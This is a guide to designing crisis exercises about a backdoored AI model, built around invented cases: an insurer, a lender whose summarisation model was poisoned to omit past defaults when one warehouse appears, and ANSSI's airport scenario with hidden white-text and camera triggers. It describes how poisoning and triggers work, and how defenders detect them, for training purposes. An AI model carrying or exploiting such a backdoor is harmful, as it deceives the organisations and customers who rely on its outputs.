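Exercises should give players practice at handling uncertainty about whether an attack is under way. RAND applied its method to an attack on information systems in 1995, in an exercise that it ran six times between January and June with senior officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) wrote in *Strategic Information Warfare* that a basic problem was telling an attack from an accident, a system failure or a thrill-seeker's hacking, and concluded that the United States might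 not know when an attack was under way. If anything, a backdoor makes this problem worse, because AI models often produce strange answers for innocent reasons. A scenario that opens with "you have discovered a backdoor" removes the uncertainty before players have had to deal with it.

Starting earlier doesn't fully solve that problem, because people who join a cyber exercise expect an attack. In ordinary work, perhaps one odd answer in many thousands comes from tampering, but players will assume that an odd answer in the exercise was included for a reason. Their success at spotting it is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well they would do in ordinary work than to an estimate of it.

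A designer who plans several runs can measure this suspicion by giving some groups a version in which the odd answer is only a software bug. Suppose that nine groups out of ten raise the alarm when there is a backdoor, and eight out of ten do so when there is only a bug. The similar rates would suggest that players were mostly reacting to being in an exercise, even though the first rate would look excellent on its own. Repeated runs of one scenario are common enough for this to be practical, as the 1995 series shows, but some participants would spend a session on an incident that never becomes a crisis.

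### Putting the warnings back

A pre-exercise move is the easiest addition for an organisation whose staff can take part from their desks. The clerk's report could arrive as a support ticket on the Monday of the week before, when the people who normally handle tickets have other work to do. This is closer to the conditions in which staff miss real warnings than any conference-room exercise. Some staff would investigate the ticket and others would close it. The main session could then start at discovery and include what happened to the ticket in the scenario's history.

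Labelling exercise messages limits how natural they can seem. For its drill, PJM added a filter to its emergency procedures web page so that participants could show only drill messages and everyone else could exclude them. Organisers need some safeguard like this, because an operator who acts on a fictional emergency as if it were real could cause a real one. But anyone who receives a ticket labelled "exercise" knows that someone wrote it on purpose. The designer can restore some doubt about which ticket matters by hiding it among, say, forty labelled ones about forgotten passwords and slow printers, though staff then have to spend time on invented problems.

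The designer also needs a plan in case someone solves the scenario during the preliminary week. The simplest precaution is to limit the early evidence so that a careful reader can establish that something is wrong with the model's output, but not that anyone tampered with the weights. A team that saves its logs that week should still have them later.

Adding a false first explanation to an exercise takes no extra time, and the French exercise had one, or at least an incomplete one. Players heard about a vulnerability in an open-source assistant, and on Day 5 the airport denied using that product. The airport used a different model from the same supplier, so players could plausibly treat its later troubles as a separate matter. The supplier then traced both problems to poisoned training data. In ANSSI's script, players learn this from an announcement and don't have to work it out. A stronger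 version would include one fact that the first explanation can't account for, such as an odd answer from a copy of the model that never received the faulty update.

The false explanation should come from a character who could be mistaken, such as the provider's support desk. Under the usual ground rules of a tabletop, players accept what the facilitator says, so they can't be blamed for believing a facilitator who says that a software update caused the odd answers. "The support desk believes that Tuesday's update caused this" is true in the fictional world even if the support desk is wrong, so players can accept the statement and still ask for proof that the update was the cause.

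An exercise with flashbacks starts at discovery and returns to the warnings later. After an hour of response, controllers stop the clock, hand out the clerk's report of 20 August and ask what the players would have done with it. This is a good way to teach because everyone can now see why the report mattered, but that hindsight also makes it nearly worthless as a test of detection. Flashbacks can also confuse players about what has happened in the scenario. If they decide that they would have saved the logs, they may expect to have them when the clock returns to 27 August, although the scenario depends on the logs being missing. Controllers should say beforehand that decisions made in a flashback don't change the present.

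A designer who wants both the surprise and a usable test can give the flashback to a second group. While the crisis team deals with the discovery, service desk staff in another room receive the same August tickets with no mention of a backdoor. The two groups meet at the end. This takes more staff and a second moderator, but it produces the only flashback result that isn't biased by hindsight.

### RAND's return to the present

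RAND's "Day After" method takes participants back much further than a week. Millot and colleagues had groups of 6 to 12 participants act as advisers to the US president. Each exercise began on "the day of" a critical change, such as a new power's threat to use nuclear weapons. The second step moved to "the day after", when someone had used them. In the third, participants returned to "the day before", months or years before the crisis, and considered which policies would make it less likely or less damaging. Every step ended with a memo to the president, so even a group that ran out of ideas had to make a decision. More than 200 people took part in four series, each with its own scenario.

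This method sets the crisis in the future. "The day before" is the participants' real present, so they choose among measures they could actually adopt the next morning. A backdoor exercise held on 1 December 2026 could therefore place the discovery on 16 July 2027, which gives the same dwell time of 227 days if the compromise happens on the day of the exercise. Players first deal with the discovery. They then return to December, when the attacker has just altered the weights and every check is still possible, and decide whether to pay for an audit of the model and whether to keep all its inputs so that a later search for the trigger could work.

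Future dates also keep the scenario's invented records from clashing with the organisation's real ones, since there are no real support tickets from next June yet. But the designer has to guess which models and detection tools will exist in July, and given how much changed between January and November 2026, that guess could look badly wrong by the time of the exercise. A scenario set in the recent past avoids this but loses the link to decisions that are still open, because the insurer can't go back to January 2026 and scan the model. Its staff could still do the "day before" step, but they would have to ask what to do now about the models they use today.

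Players return for this final step knowing what went wrong, so it doesn't test whether they would have noticed anything. That knowledge also tempts them to recommend auditing only the model that turned out to be bad. A fairer task would give them a fixed budget for all the organisation's models without saying which is compromised. Auditing every model might then look expensive compared with better logging, which would help with many kinds of incident.

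The evidence that the method improves decisions is thin. Millot and colleagues report that many participants concluded that US policy should concentrate on preventing such crises, even though the exercises centred on the use of nuclear weapons. But the third step asked them about prevention, so this conclusion isn't surprising. RAND designed the method to learn what policy experts thought, and presented the results as schools of thought with no statistical weight.

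RAND still uses the name in a series about artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost towards a future transformed by AI. One scenario begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises based on that scenario, with 119 participants in total. Each exercise therefore had about twelve people, a realistic size for the crisis team of an insurer or its regulator.

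### A clock for one day

For an organisation with a single eight-hour day, a start at the first warning, a fixed time for discovery and a short return to the present seems the best combination. For the insurer it could look like this:

| Room time | Scenario time | What players do |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | Thursday 20 August, from 9:00 | Receive the clerk's report among other tickets and decide how to treat it |
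| 10:00–11:00 | Monday 24 August, from 10:00 | Hear the provider's support desk blame an update, and accept this or ask for proof |
| 11:00–15:30 | Thursday 27 August, from 11:00 | Learn of the compromise, if they haven't recognised it already, and respond |
| 15:30–17:00 | The real present | Choose measures for the models they use now |

The clock runs at normal speed within each of the first three blocks, so evaluators can time decisions, and time is compressed only in the jumps between them. Players spend two hours on the warnings, which leaves more than half of the day for the response. The start of the third block works like a leg-up for the defenders. They have a real chance to find the compromise before then, but if they don't, controllers reveal it at 11:00 so that the exercise can continue. Evaluators should record whether the defenders found the compromise or were told about it.

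Controllers have to account for what happens during each jump. If players ask for the agent's command logs at 9:40 on 20 August, the logs should be available on the 24th. If they approve a reinstallation, some of the logs should be gone. Controllers therefore need to prepare at least two versions of the later evidence.

A group might also recognise the compromise within the first hour. Discovery then falls on 20 August, the dwell time drops to 220 days, and anything dated from 21 to 27 August may no longer make sense, because the insurer would have switched the model off. The evidence that the response depends on should therefore be dated before 20 August, because the players' decisions cannot change anything that happened before then.

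## Backdated injects and other evidence from before the start

Suppose at 9:30 on 1 December a controller hands the players a support ticket dated 9 October. The ticket is a backdated inject. The players have missed the chance to act on it in October, but they can ask who wrote it, what that person knew and which other records from that week survive. A concealed phase of several months may need a dozen items like this. The items have to be consistent with one another, with the ground truth timeline and with how the players' organisation actually keeps its records.

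### How players learn about the past

A backdated inject tests only investigation. Planners can test detection by sending staff a ticket in a preliminary week, like GridEx's Move 0. If staff close the ticket that week, controllers can later give it to the crisis team as evidence to investigate, with the real closing comment attached. Players then can't object that a colleague would never have written that comment.

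A facilitator can also state the past as fact, as CISA did in a June 2024 tabletop exercise on AI. The AI system in the scenario was a filter that had been in use for over six months and had recently been retrained. Players learned on Day 8 of the scenario that its dataset was poisoned. A couple of sentences established a history that would otherwise have taken many documents, and the retraining was a fair clue to the poisoning.

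The drawback of backstory is that players can't examine it. If the facilitator says that an analyst checked an alert in October and found nothing wrong, players have to accept that. When the same sentence is on a ticket with the analyst's name and a date, they can treat it as one person's opinion and decide that the analyst was mistaken. Backstory is therefore best for facts that everyone in the organisation would know, such as how long it has used the model. Anything that somebody may have got wrong should be a backdated inject.

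ANSSI's script for the Paris exercise included a question about how players would analyse past data to trace an attack, but no past data for them to analyse. The story already contained suitable material. In the last inject, the supplier explains that attackers had put the office assistant's trigger into phishing emails as white text, which a human reader wouldn't see. Controllers could have handed over one of those emails early on and let players find the hidden text themselves. The airport's security team also works out that people waved strange symbols at the cameras shortly before an evacuation, but players are only told this and never get the footage.

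### Evidence planted in working systems

In a live technical exercise, designers can plant the evidence in the machines for players to find. The US military academies' cyber exercise was doing this by 2006. According to TaoSecurity's *Comments on SANS CDX Briefing* (2006), 13 people from the National Security Agency, known as "tainters", spent about 80 hours in total, or about six hours each, building virtual machines and then tampering with them. The six defending teams had two weeks to examine the machines before they had to switch them on and defend them.

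Locked Shields, the annual live-fire exercise of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, has used the same idea on a larger scale. *Locked Shields 2013* (Kasak, 2013) describes ten teams of about ten people who took over networks that already contained malware, backdoored programs and web applications, unpatched software and configuration mistakes. Every team received reports of some of these flaws at the beginning, yet attackers could still use them against many teams on the second day. The teams shared useful information in a chat channel, but it had too many messages for anyone to follow. Customers of a shared model could easily have the same trouble, with one firm's warning lost among hundreds of other messages.

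The designer has to create a history for a planted backdoor. If the designer installs it in November but the story dates it to March, the file dates, logs and backups all have to fit March. Otherwise a careful player will notice that the whole network was built the week before the exercise, and players will then have good reason to distrust every date they find.

*Designing Digital Forensics Challenges for Multinational Cyber Defense Exercises* (Hauptman, 2016) gives an idea of how much work it takes to create a believable past. Hauptman and three technical experts spent seven months preparing a three-day forensics challenge for Locked Shields 2016, which included inventing a history of user activity. Teams had to copy a disk and a computer's memory, examine network traffic, recover deleted files and write a report. The year before, the organisers had provided simple two-column forms, and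 several teams gave very terse answers. The 2016 template asked for a fuller account built around a timeline of events. Requiring a timeline would also help in a backdoor exercise, because controllers could compare it with the ground truth to see which dates the players recovered. Hauptman judged the challenge's difficulty about right but thought the timing still needed work.

Recent editions still use prepared evidence. The training company Hack The Box (2026) wrote forensics challenges into the storyline of Locked Shields 2026, which ended on 24 April. Teams had to analyse the artefacts and answer questions about them while they wrote situation reports and kept their systems running. They also faced about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), so investigating past events competed for time with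 defending against current attacks. Tammsoo (2026), in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, notes that Locked Shields gives points for forensic investigation as well as for keeping services available, and cites research which found that teams often let the scoring guide their priorities. If an exercise rewards only uptime, players will probably ignore backdated evidence.

Most exercises about a shared model don't need a cyber range. Controllers can give the technical players an invented log file to search and supply everything else as documents. Somebody still has to generate the file, but a few months of log entries are much easier to keep consistent than a few months of activity across an entire network.

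### A worked timeline

The insurer's timeline included almost no events inside the provider, where much of the evidence is. A second invented case, set in 2026, fills that gap. A lender uses a shared model to summarise about 400 business loan applications a day. Attackers have poisoned the model's training data so that its summaries omit earlier defaults whenever a loan is secured by goods in one warehouse. They control several companies that store goods there and borrow from lenders that use the model.

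| Date | Days before play | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 303 | Attackers break into the provider | The attackers |
| 10 March | 266 | They poison the training data | The attackers |
| 2 May | 213 | The provider releases the model | Everyone knew of the release, only the attackers of the backdoor |
| 20 May | 195 | The lender starts using the model | The lender and the provider |
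| 14 July | 140 | First activation: the summary omits a default and the lender grants the loan | The attackers, who got the money |
| 9 October | 53 | Second activation: a credit officer notices the omission, refuses the loan and reports a fault | The officer and the service desk, who took it for an ordinary error |
| 1 December | 0 | Third activation, and play begins | The players, from the first inject |

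If players recognise the compromise on the first day, the dwell time is 303 days from the break-in. That is very long for criminals, but the attackers had to wait 90 days for the model's release and then needed time to set up companies and apply for loans.

The right-hand column is the one designers are most likely to leave out. It shows what each person knew on each date, and a document from that date may contain only what its author knew then. The template for the *Controller/Evaluator Handbook* includes a list of major events at each venue, where a timeline like this would fit, but no record of who knew what.

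### What 90 days of logs leave out

Suppose the lender stores the model's inputs and answers for 90 days. On 1 December, the oldest surviving entry is from 2 September. The lender has used the model for 195 days by then, so it can't inspect the first 105 days, or 54% of its exposure window. The July activation falls in that period, so no log of it survives.

Ninety days is a realistic log retention period. Kutscher calls it standard, but advises defenders to keep logs for much longer and to copy important ones, especially application and administrative logs, to central storage. Some network devices store so little data locally that investigators find hardly anything on them.

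For any record, let d be its date, R the number of days the organisation keeps it and t the current date on the scenario clock. The record still exists if

$$t - d \le R$$

The October entry will still be available on 1 December only if logs are kept for at least 53 days, and the July entry only if they are kept for at least 140. Covering the lender's entire use of the model would take 195 days of logs, and the provider would need 303 days to look up the original break-in. A full year of logs would cover everything in this scenario. The retention period therefore affects the difficulty of the exercise as much as the trigger does, so designers shouldn't just copy a 90-day period from elsewhere.

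The dates also show a missed opportunity. When the credit officer reported the fault on 9 October, the July entry was 87 days old and would be deleted in three days. A search of the logs for similar omissions by 12 October could have found both activations and perhaps what they had in common. A service desk that closed the ticket and planned to revisit it the following week would have been too late. In the discussion after the exercise, this example makes a better case for following up odd answers than general advice would.

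Deletion continues during play. The October entry lasts until 7 January. If controllers move the scenario clock to mid-January, the entry will be gone unless players have ordered a halt to deletion, so controllers need to note whether and when they did.

Other records last longer than logs. The lender keeps each loan file for years, and the file for the July loan contains the application and the model's summary. Players who ask for every loan secured on goods in that warehouse can find the first activation without any logs. But the file doesn't record the model's version or the exact input it received, so players can use it to show that the summary was wrong, but not why. The designer should look for such records before deciding that an event has left no trace, because players who know the business will think of them within minutes.

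### The list of injects

For backdated injects, the designer needs to add three columns to the usual events list: the date on the item, the people who could have seen it then, and whether it still exists. The lender's list might begin like this:

| Date on the item | Item | When players receive it | Who could have seen it then | Status on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Provider's closed ticket about an unusual log-in | On request, from 13:00 | Provider's security staff | Ticket exists, the log behind it does not |
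| 10 March | Change history of the training data | On request, from 14:00, or at 15:00 if nobody asks | Provider's data team | Exists |
| 2 May | Release note with good benchmark scores | 9:00, with the opening papers | Any customer | Exists |
| 14 July | Log entry for the first activation | Never | Lender's IT staff, until 12 October | Deleted |
| 14 July | Loan file with the model's summary | On request, from 10:30 | Loan officer | Exists |
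| 22 September | Ticket about a summary in the wrong language | 9:30, with other tickets | Service desk | Exists, and has an innocent cause |
| 9 October | Ticket about the missing default | 9:30, with other tickets | Credit officer and service desk | Exists |
| 9 October | Log entry for the second activation | 30 minutes after a request | Lender's IT staff | Exists until 7 January |
| 1 December | Phone call about the third activation | 9:00 | Credit officer | Ordinary inject, not backdated |

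Players receive three of these nine items only if they ask for them. Backdated injects are most useful here, because a request is evidence of how players think. A team that asks for the July loan file has understood that the problem may be older than its logs. The designer must write these items in advance, even though players may never see them.

Players can also ask for the change history, but the provider sends it at 15:00 regardless, because nobody can trace the odd summaries to the poisoned data without it. The history is a contingency inject with an old date. Under the Department of Homeland Security manual, such exercises are expected to have many contingent events, and controllers use the events list to track what each side has uncovered. For a backdoor exercise, it would be enough to tick each item and note the time and whether players asked for it or received it automatically.

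The table includes delays because real IT departments take a while to retrieve old logs, and a provider under suspicion will probably consult its lawyers before it shares security tickets with a customer. Players will also learn to ask for everything if it all arrives within a minute. A half-hour delay makes them choose what to request and is still short enough for a one-day exercise.

### Keeping the past consistent

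Every item has to agree with the ground truth timeline, including details that the designer never meant as clues. If the July summary gives the model's name as "version 3.1" but the provider released 3.1 in August, players can't know that it's a typing error. They might reasonably conclude that somebody forged the file, and spend an hour investigating. File names and properties need the same care. A ticket from October shouldn't have properties showing that the exercise designer created it on 17 November, and no file name should contain the word "poisoned".

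Players should not be able to read anything that the organisation would have deleted. Designers usually make this mistake because they want players to find a good clue. A log from 14 July, for example, turns up in December despite the 90-day rule, and players who know their own retention policy will notice. It's better to move the clue to a record that would have survived, such as the loan file, or to mention it in a later email that someone kept. The provider's ticket from 3 February does this. The log of the suspicious log-in was deleted long ago, and all that remains is an analyst's remark that the employee was probably travelling. As in a real investigation, players can't check the remark.

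Hindsight is harder to keep out because the person writing the October ticket already knows about the backdoor. Nobody at the service desk could have used the words "backdoor" or "trigger", or connected the omission with the warehouse. A believable entry would read, "Summary left out earlier default. Advised user to check the original documents. Closed." This includes the important fact but presents it as a routine problem. If the writer adds that the officer found the omission "deeply worrying", the ticket points players towards the backdoor, and they may wonder why such a worried person did nothing for seven weeks. Writers can test the ticket by showing it to someone who doesn't know the plot and asking what they would have done that day. If they would have called the security team at once, the ticket is too strong for a scenario in which nobody did.

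The evidence also has to include a believable number of innocent anomalies, or players could solve the exercise by scrolling through the log until they found the one odd entry. The lender's log covers 90 days at 400 summaries a day, or 36,000 entries before play starts. If the model leaves out something important in one summary in 1,000 for ordinary reasons, the log will contain about 36 innocent omissions and one caused by the backdoor. Players who search for incomplete summaries will then find about 37, and have to work out what makes one of them different.

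The ground truth should list these innocent anomalies with their causes. Otherwise a controller asked unexpectedly about the ticket from 22 September may improvise and accidentally turn it into a clue. The designer should also check the innocent cases for patterns. If 30 of the 36 involve restaurants, someone will suspect that restaurants matter. Kasak listed simulating users and legitimate traffic among the open problems of Locked Shields 2013. An organisation could reduce the work by taking real tickets, removing names and other confidential details, and changing the dates. Real tickets are also duller than invented ones, so players are less likely to mistake them for clues.

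### When the evidence is missing

The missing July log needs its own line in the events list, with a sender, a recipient and an expected player action, like any other inject. If players ask for the log and a controller replies, "We don't have that," they can't tell whether the lender has no log or the designer forgot to write one. Most will assume the designer forgot, and stop asking. A character should give the answer and explain the reason. For example, the lender's IT department could write that it keeps the model's inputs and answers for 90 days, that the oldest entry is from 2 September and that it deletes the oldest day's entries every night.

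After that message, players can stop the nightly deletion, ask which other records cover the summer, and ask whether the provider kept its own copy of the inputs and for how long. They also have to decide what to tell the regulator about the 105 days for which they can neither confirm nor rule out further activations. They would not face that decision in an exercise where every request succeeds.

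The designer should decide what caused each gap in the evidence and enter it in the ground truth timeline, because the cause affects what players can infer. A retention policy deletes everything of a certain age, so the gap it leaves is not evidence about the attackers. A 40-minute gap in an otherwise complete log suggests that someone deleted entries. Hauptman named anti-forensics, the deliberate hiding or destruction of traces, as an area that the 2016 challenge could have developed further. If the attackers in the lender's case never entered the lender's network, they couldn't have removed anything from its logs, and a suspicious gap there would contradict the scenario. Such a gap would be plausible in the provider's logs, because the attackers did get in there.

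An exercise can leave out only so much evidence. If the July log, the July loan file and the October ticket have all disappeared, players have only one strange summary from that morning and can't make progress. They will probably blame the exercise. A reasonable precaution is to give players at least two independent ways to learn every fact that the rest of the script requires. For instance, they could learn of the July activation from the loan file or from a second lender that kept its logs for longer.

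### Errors in published material

Even careful organisations let inconsistencies through. In ANSSI's script for the French exercise, the Day 6 injects are out of order. As written, the airport evacuates at 12:30 am because of what its staff call yet another false alarm, but the report of an unusual number of false alarms comes 16 hours later, at 4:30 pm. The most likely explanation is that someone mixed up am and pm. On Day 4, a journalist also contacts the trading company's press team at "12:30AM", which makes much more sense at lunchtime. If the report came at 4:30 am and the evacuation at 12:30 pm, the Day 6 events are in order.

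The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* includes a sample events list in which the fire department's tornado message reports 84 affected structures in Central City and, in the next sentence, 16. One of the course's sample evaluation guides is for Liberty County but cites Hamilton County's emergency plan, probably because someone adapted an older document. In a tornado exercise, a player can clear up such inconsistencies with a question, and the answer changes little.

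Errors in dates and version numbers do more damage in an exercise about a hidden compromise, because players rely on those details as evidence. In CISA's AI tabletop, for example, the version of the model changes between injects. Players who notice may infer that there are two versions and that the attackers poisoned only one. In the lender's case, a team could reasonably draw this conclusion from the evidence it had and announce that customers on the other version are safe. Evaluators would then have to decide whether to mark the team down for a false statement that the script had caused.

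A spreadsheet can catch many of these errors. One column can subtract the date on each item from the date of play and compare the result with the retention period. Another can check that the model version on each item was available on that date. Neither check will catch the problem of 84 and 16 structures, or a ticket whose writer shows too much foresight. To find those, the designer needs a reader who sees only the injects and tries to reconstruct the timeline. Where that timeline differs from the ground truth, the evidence is either deliberately misleading or contains a mistake.

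If an error comes up during play, controllers should correct it openly, even if that makes the exercise less realistic. Announcing that one document has the wrong version number takes ten seconds. Inventing an explanation within the story, as some controllers will prefer to do, adds to a backstory that already has to be consistent across 303 days. The ground truth advisor described in the Department of Homeland Security manual, who checks unscripted injects, should decide which to do.

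### "We would have caught that"

Players who learn that their organisation missed something for months often object that it would have noticed. Sometimes they are defending their pride, but they may also be right, and the designer can't tell which without knowing the organisation's real controls.

Under the Department of Homeland Security manual's method, planners chart how information really moves through the organisation before the first main planning meeting. They record which systems connect which departments, who uses them and for what purpose, along with any informal channels. Each inject should then use or imitate a channel on the chart. For the lender, the chart would have to show where a credit officer reports a bad summary. If officers in practice complain to a colleague and fix the text by hand, the October evidence should be a chat message rather than a formal ticket.

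The designer can also get the organisation to agree to the facts in advance. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* includes a sample extent-of-play agreement, in which the participating organisations and the exercise director settle the conditions for an exercise. It isn't legally binding, and the sample deals with objectives, participants and hours of play. A backdoor exercise could add a page on the past:

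- how long the organisation keeps each kind of log, and whether it stores the model's inputs at all
- which alerts staff review, and who can close one
- how many of the model's answers someone checks against the source
- what the organisation knew about the model when it approved it

Somebody on the planning team has to supply these facts, and under the manual's rules planning team members can't be players. The person who knows the logs best is often the one the crisis team would need, so a deputy or a records manager may be a better choice. The person who signs the page should see only the questions, not the timeline.

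The completed page is sensitive because it lists real gaps in the organisation's defences. It probably shouldn't go into a handbook that all controllers and evaluators receive.

Some complaints can be settled with arithmetic. Suppose that a player at the lender points out that a quality team compares 5% of all summaries with the original documents, and would have found the problem. There were two activations before 1 December. If the team picks its sample at random and never misses an omission, the chance that it checked at least one of the two is

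$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 10\%$$

The control is real, but nine times out of ten it would have found nothing. For an even chance, the team would have had to check about 29% of summaries. The player's contribution is still useful, because the lender now knows how well its sample can detect a rare fault. If the team concentrates on large loans and the July loan was large, the check was more likely to catch it and the player has a point.

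Before the exercise, the designer can also test the script against past behaviour by asking the service desk how it handled its last ten reports of wrong AI output. If it closed eight without looking for similar cases, the October ticket is plausible enough to use. If it investigated all ten, the script is unfair to the service desk and needs a different reason for the delay, such as the officer correcting the summary without telling anyone.

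Sometimes the organisation would have caught an earlier activation. A lender that followed Kutscher's advice and kept a year of logs should have the July entry on 1 December, and the designer shouldn't remove it to save the plot. Players who find both earlier activations in their own logs by 10:00 have earned their advantage. The difficulty can then come from elsewhere, such as the provider, whose records may be much worse, or the other lenders, who may have no logs from the summer.

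Tammsoo cites a study of tabletop exercises on industrial control systems, which found that scenarios should be plausible in the participants' own context and hard enough to make them uncomfortable, but still allow them to succeed in the end. A backdated history that fits the organisation's real controls helps with both. It removes the easiest excuse for ignoring the result, and players can recover only evidence that they could also have recovered in a real investigation.

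If players raise a complaint that nobody can settle during play, the facilitator can write it down and move on. For example, if a player says "Our monitoring would have flagged this in July," someone can test that after the exercise by feeding the real monitoring system an invented July summary and seeing whether it raises an alert.

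## Staging the activation and assessing the players

A trigger that appears in one use in 100 million won't turn up by chance during a one-day exercise, so controllers have to supply it. This is fair because the exercise portrays the day when the trigger did appear. It is harder to supply the trigger without pointing players straight to the answer.

At the lender, the trigger is a loan application that offers goods in one particular warehouse as security. On the morning of 1 December, controllers could give players ten applications, several of which involve stored goods, along with the model's summaries. A credit officer then phones to say that one summary leaves out an earlier default. Players know which summary is wrong, but any of perhaps 20 details in the application might have caused the omission. The model may also have simply made a mistake.

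Nobody needs a real backdoored model for this, since a controller can write the summaries beforehand. But players will want to resubmit the application with something changed, and a controller has to answer for the model. The ground truth therefore needs a rule for how the model behaves, as well as a record of what it has already done:

| Players' test | Model's summary |
|---|---|
| Same application again | Leaves out the default |
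| Same application, different warehouse | Includes the default |
| Another borrower with a past default, same warehouse | Leaves out the default |
| Same application, warehouse name misspelt | Includes the default if the trigger is strict, leaves it out if it is loose |
| Borrower with no past default, same warehouse | Looks normal |

Designers could easily forget the last case, in which the trigger is present but the borrower has no default to leave out. A tester who happened to pick such a borrower would wrongly rule out the warehouse.

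Tests like these can identify the trigger quickly. If it is a single detail, players can remove half of the 20 details, see whether the default reappears and keep halving. This takes about five tests, or 25 minutes at five minutes each. Simple halving doesn't work if the trigger combines two details, but removing one detail at a time would still reveal both in 20 tests. A designer who wants the trigger to stay hidden until the afternoon needs a reason why players can't run tests. The provider could withdraw the model at 9:30 as a precaution, perhaps at the players' request.

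### From denial to evacuation at the airport

The French exercise staged its main activation at the fictional Northgate International Airport. In ANSSI's briefing for the controllers, a state-backed group poisons a supplier's video-surveillance model to disrupt this one strategic customer. The players don't know this, and have already spent an hour and a half on the same supplier's office assistant when the airport enters the story.

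The airport first appears when it responds to press reports linking it to the data leak. It denies using the open-source assistant and says it uses only proprietary surveillance models. Players can infer that the known vulnerability doesn't reach the airport through the assistant, but not that the airport is safe, because both products come from one supplier. The airport also boasts that its system recognises armed people and can make decisions by itself, which gives players a clue to what could go wrong.

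Next, the surveillance team reports more false alarms than it can handle. A new camera, an unusual crowd or an attack could explain this. A backdoor fits slightly awkwardly, since one with a strict trigger would raise false alarms only while the trigger was in view. Either someone has been showing the trigger to the cameras repeatedly or something else is wrong as well, and the script leaves this open. Players who ask for the time and camera of each alarm are taking the right approach.

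The system then detects armed people who aren't there and orders a general evacuation. Players must now decide whether to take away the system's power to evacuate the airport, which they can do even though they still don't know the cause. This is probably the best test in the strand, because a team that waits for a diagnosis leaves the system able to order another evacuation on a false alarm.

After the evacuation, the airport's security staff find people on the recordings who waved strange symbols shortly beforehand, and they conclude that an attacker exploited the system. Players can now suspect a trigger, but one coincidence is weak evidence, and they could check it against the earlier false alarms. If, for example, a symbol was in view before 38 of 40 false alarms and in none of 200 quiet periods, players who had those counts could reach the staff's conclusion themselves. In the script,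 players instead receive that conclusion along with the observation.

Finally, in ANSSI's script, the supplier announces that attackers poisoned its training data. It describes the trigger in each of the two products, says the attacker behind the airport's false alarms was supposedly state-sponsored, without naming a state, and explains that the attackers hired people to hold up the symbol. The explanation is so complete that players no longer have to ask what else the models may have learned from the poisoned data, which is the hardest question. The supplier doesn't say how it knows there isn't a third trigger, or whether other customers' cameras would react to the same symbol. The discussion questions that follow are about protecting future training, so nobody has to decide whether to switch the airport's system back on.

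ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, a summary of the participants' discussions, reports that they saw the difficulty of identifying the exact trigger as an obstacle to warning customers and fixing the model. They also found it hard to tell an attack on an AI system from a malfunction, but the last inject solved both problems for them.

The exercise would be more realistic if the supplier shared less information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a crisis over a fictional AI model. The governments depended on what the developer chose to share. In a backdoor exercise, the supplier could at first announce only that it has found unauthorised changes to its training data and doesn't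 yet know which models they affected.

### One organisation or many

A hard case makes the designer's choices easier to judge. Suppose a second lender has used the same model since June and has seen nothing odd. The lender must decide by the end of the day whether to keep using the model. If it stops, staff must summarise 400 applications a day themselves. At 20 minutes each, that is about 133 hours of work a day, or 17 people.

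Activating the backdoor at many organisations makes it easier for players to recognise an attack and agree on a response. In CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022), a US national exercise with more than 2,000 participants, planners adapted one core attack to each organisation. Some players said their incident might not have reached senior leaders as quickly if they hadn't known others were dealing with something similar. News reports about other victims also helped players confirm that their technical problems came from an attack.

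That help may be more than the designer wants to give, because every additional victim narrows the list of suspects. Suppose that each firm has 30 suppliers and that any given supplier serves 30% of firms. The first affected firm has 29 innocent suppliers. On average, about nine of them would also serve a second affected firm, about three would serve a third as well, and fewer than one would serve all four. The calculation overstates a little how quickly the list shrinks, since a few very large suppliers serve almost every firm, but four simultaneous activations would still come close to identifying the provider.

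With only one activation, the first lender has to decide whether to tell anyone, and the second has to act on a single report from a competitor. Its own lack of trouble proves little. If its staff would notice 2% of activations, the chance that they noticed none out of five is

$$0.98^5 \approx 90\%$$

Five activations would look almost the same as none from inside the firm. If a dozen victims were in the news, most managers would suspend the model without much discussion, so a single activation tests their judgement better. A single activation suits an ordinary-context trigger, while a date trigger would be implausible if only one firm noticed anything. For a one-day exercise with several lenders, a reasonable compromise is one activation in the morning and a second at another lender after lunch.

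### Finding the trigger, hearing it or never learning it

Letting players find the trigger themselves is the most satisfying option, and it tests whether they can form a hypothesis and check it. But they may never find the trigger. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (2024) notes that planned parts of an exercise can go unexplored because the team didn't ask the right question at the right time. If everything after lunch depends on the warehouse, one missed question could ruin the afternoon.

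Telling players the trigger keeps the exercise on schedule and leaves time for the response. It also makes the second lender's decision much easier. If two of its 400 daily applications involve that warehouse, staff can check those two by hand and let the model summarise the rest. They can also search the lender's stored inputs for past cases. If they didn't know the trigger, they would have to check all 400 by hand to get the same protection, and the model would save no work.

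If players don't learn the trigger during the exercise, they have to choose between suspending the model, paying for checks and accepting an unknown risk. This version is the most realistic for a customer without access to the weights. But players may feel cheated, or suspect that the designer never worked out an answer. Controllers can deal with that by revealing the trigger in the debrief.

It seems best to let players discover the trigger but set a time for revealing it. At 14:00, for example, another lender could report that all of its bad summaries involved one warehouse. Evaluators note whether players already knew. A designer who mainly wants to test the second lender's decision should ask for it at 13:30, before that report arrives, and again at 15:00. Comparing the two answers shows how much the decision depended on knowing the trigger.

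### The possibility of a second trigger

Even a correct answer about the warehouse doesn't rule out other triggers. The supplier in the French exercise had one poisoned dataset and two triggers, though in different products. The possibility of another trigger could reverse the second lender's decision. The lender can keep using the model if it has never financed goods in that warehouse and the warehouse is the only trigger, but a filter for the warehouse wouldn't protect it against a different trigger.

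Telling players that a model may still be unsafe after they find one trigger has drawbacks, but letting them believe it is safe teaches a worse lesson. Nobody can resolve the question in a day. Players may start to blame the backdoor for every odd answer, and executives who came for a decision may leave thinking that no AI model is usable.

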